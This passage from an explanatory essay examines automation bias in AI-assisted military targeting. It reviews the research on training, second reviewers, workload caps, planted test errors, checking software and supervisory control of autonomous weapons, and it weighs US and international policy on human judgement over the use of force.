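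The training did not protect people against a different kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the participants followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who had been trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look for missed alarms any more than before. These results suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

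A training programme for commanders and their staff would have to include each important kind of failure, such as a missed track, a wrong label, a dead transponder receiver and an out-of-date record. It would also need repeating when an update changed how the software fails. Too many staged failures could lead people to trust the system too little. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people who first encountered a system's weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

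*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams too. But professional experience reduces it. In a mammography study that Romeo and Conti cite, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20% when the AI score was wrong, while very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise may also explain why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians.

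### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer should catch mistakes that the first one misses. If each independently finds 60% of the AI's errors, together they miss only 16%. But people who know that someone else is checking may look less carefully. If each then finds only 40%, together they miss 36%, only slightly less than the 40% that one careful reviewer would miss.

People may ease off when they share a task, whether their partner is a person or a machine. In Skitka's flight simulator, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. In 2023 Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Those who believed that a robot had already inspected the boards found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2.

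A second reviewer is more likely to help if they see the original evidence but neither the software's label nor their colleague's answer. Reviewing every assessment twice would double the work. A headquarters could instead send a random tenth of assessments for blind review and use the results to estimate how many mistakes the first reviewers miss. Assessments for important attacks could still get two full reviews.

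Evidence is mixed on whether making reviewers feel more responsible reduces their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But Romeo and Conti cite a later study of job selection in which stressing people's responsibility did not make them check more, whereas telling them about possible AI errors did. An officer threatened with punishment may also do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which could mean following the AI.

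### Limits on approvals and the power to slow down

A headquarters can also limit how many assessments one person approves in an hour. For the reviewer in the earlier example, the 70% rule of thumb would set the limit at 35 an hour. The cap stops a growing backlog from shortening every check, though it doesn't make anyone more careful. The commander then has to choose openly between adding reviewers and carrying out fewer attacks.

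American laboratory rules cap the workload of technicians who screen slides for cervical cancer. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. A more senior examiner must also recheck at least 10% of the slides the technician judged normal. These rules show that an organisation can enforce a cap, but not that a cap would improve targeting. A cell preparing attacks on fixed buildings could leave assessments above the cap until the next day, but a ship facing 40 missiles could not wait.

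Someone must have the authority to slow the tempo, for example by pausing planned attacks when a database is out of date or reviewers fall behind. On USS *Gettysburg*, a known failure of the IFF equipment would have been a good reason to demand other evidence before firing. The authority to pause does little good if the officer who holds it is also accountable for the number of targets struck. An opponent who learned what triggers a pause could cause one, for instance by sending decoys, so a force would need separate rules for self-defense.

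### What disagreement can reveal

If reviewers almost never reject a system's output, either the system is nearly perfect or the reviews achieve little. Recording how often reviewers disagree with the system can therefore reveal that they are approving its output without properly checking it, especially when tests have shown that the software is wrong one time in ten. But a higher rate of disagreement isn't always better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

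Reviewers with very different skill can also have the same rate of disagreement with the system. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who rejects 60% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones will disagree with it 7.8% of the time. Someone who rejects 7.8% of outputs at random will have the same rate but catch only about 8% of the wrong ones on average. To tell the two apart, the headquarters must find out which rejections were justified.

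Planting mistakes in AI-generated threat assessments can help reduce errors. Airport security systems insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether screeners notice them. A targeting cell could plant false targets in exercises or in a copy of its system and record whether staff catch them. Doing this in live operations would be dangerous, because a planted target that staff missed might be passed to a weapon.

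Staff also need to be able to disagree with their superiors, as the *Gettysburg* case showed. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 airline accidents involving crew errors and found that in 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. The study did not compare these accidents with safe flights, so it cannot show how many of them better challenges would have prevented.

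A commander can make dissent easier by asking junior staff for their views first and recording objections. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more creatively when someone in their group sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Appointing an official sceptic may therefore achieve less than protecting someone who has real doubts. A one-minute engagement leaves no time for debate, so the crew would have to agree beforehand on a short phrase that means the commander must recheck one fact.

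### What a second program can catch

A second program can repeat a simple check thousands of times without fatigue. It is most useful when it compares the assessment with a source that the original software did not use.

| Mistake | Possible check | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-date target record | Compare the date of the record with newer images | Copying the record has given it a new date |
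| A civilian building labelled as military | Look it up on a public map | The map has the same mistake or omits the building |
| A lorry labelled as a rocket launcher | Run a classifier trained on different images | Neither classifier has seen that kind of lorry |
| A false missile count | Compare it with the original sensor messages | The fault has already altered those messages |

Armed forces have adopted some of these checks after failures, as NORAD did after the false alarms of 1980 and Central Command did after the Minab strike.

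Using a second program to check the first can fail when both rely on the same data. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, ten because the software misread an image and ten because a database is out of date. A second program that uses new images but the same database might catch nine of the ten misread images and none of the ten outdated entries. For those ten entries, the commander would see that the two programs agree and might trust the result more than if only one program had produced it.

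A checking program also adds work. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct targets, it produces 49 false warnings along with the nine real mistakes it finds. Reviewing all 58 at 72 seconds each would take about 70 minutes. That is acceptable before a planned air campaign but too long during a missile raid, when the program should check only for contradictions that would change the decision to fire.

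### Should people set the limits and let machines act?

Under all these remedies, a person still checks individual assessments. An opposing proposal is for people to decide in advance what a machine may do, then supervise it while it detects, selects and attacks targets. Engineers call this supervisory control. A commander might authorise a ship's guns to shoot down anything that approaches from one direction above a certain speed during the next ten minutes, and could stop them at any time.

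Some argue that a person should decide whether to start an autonomous weapon's cycle but should not have to approve each engagement. They say people are too slow to approve each one, and that doing so wastes their judgement on the part of the work they do worst. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, argued in 2023 for human approval at the start because future battles will move too fast for approval at every step. Experiments in which reviewers made an accurate machine's results worse give this view some support.

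The proposal works best where the targets are distinctive, civilians are absent and delay is deadly. Several navies already use close-in guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. But limits can only cover situations someone has foreseen, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

A supervisor may also notice a mistake too late. If a machine attacks one object every ten seconds and the supervisor needs two minutes to recognise an error and stop it, the machine can attack 12 more objects before then. People are also bad at watching a system that rarely fails, as Bainbridge found. If the supervisor must understand every engagement well enough to stop it, the system can again work only as fast as the supervisor does.

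Setting limits in advance also raises a legal objection, because whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive depends on who is near the target at the time of the attack, and a commander who set the limits an hour earlier may not know. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For others it proposed restrictions on targets, area and duration, use only where civilians are absent, and supervision by someone able to intervene. A missile-defence system at sea could meet those conditions, unlike software that picks suspected fighters from a city's population.

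### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, training, interfaces that operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require a person to approve every attack. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need.

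The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Software that only recommends targets to a person can fall outside it, although that person may have just seconds to disagree.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision-support systems. It calls on governments to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

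American policy has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a new AI strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He also told the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The strategy did not replace the directive. The following month, at an international summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present, not including the United States or China, endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

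Neither the 2023 directive nor the declaration sets a measurable standard for human judgement or automation bias. They don't specify a minimum review time, a maximum number of approvals per hour or the share of planted mistakes a reviewer must catch. A force could claim to have followed the declaration's advice on training after giving its officers a one-hour lecture on automation bias, even if it allowed them only 20 seconds per target.
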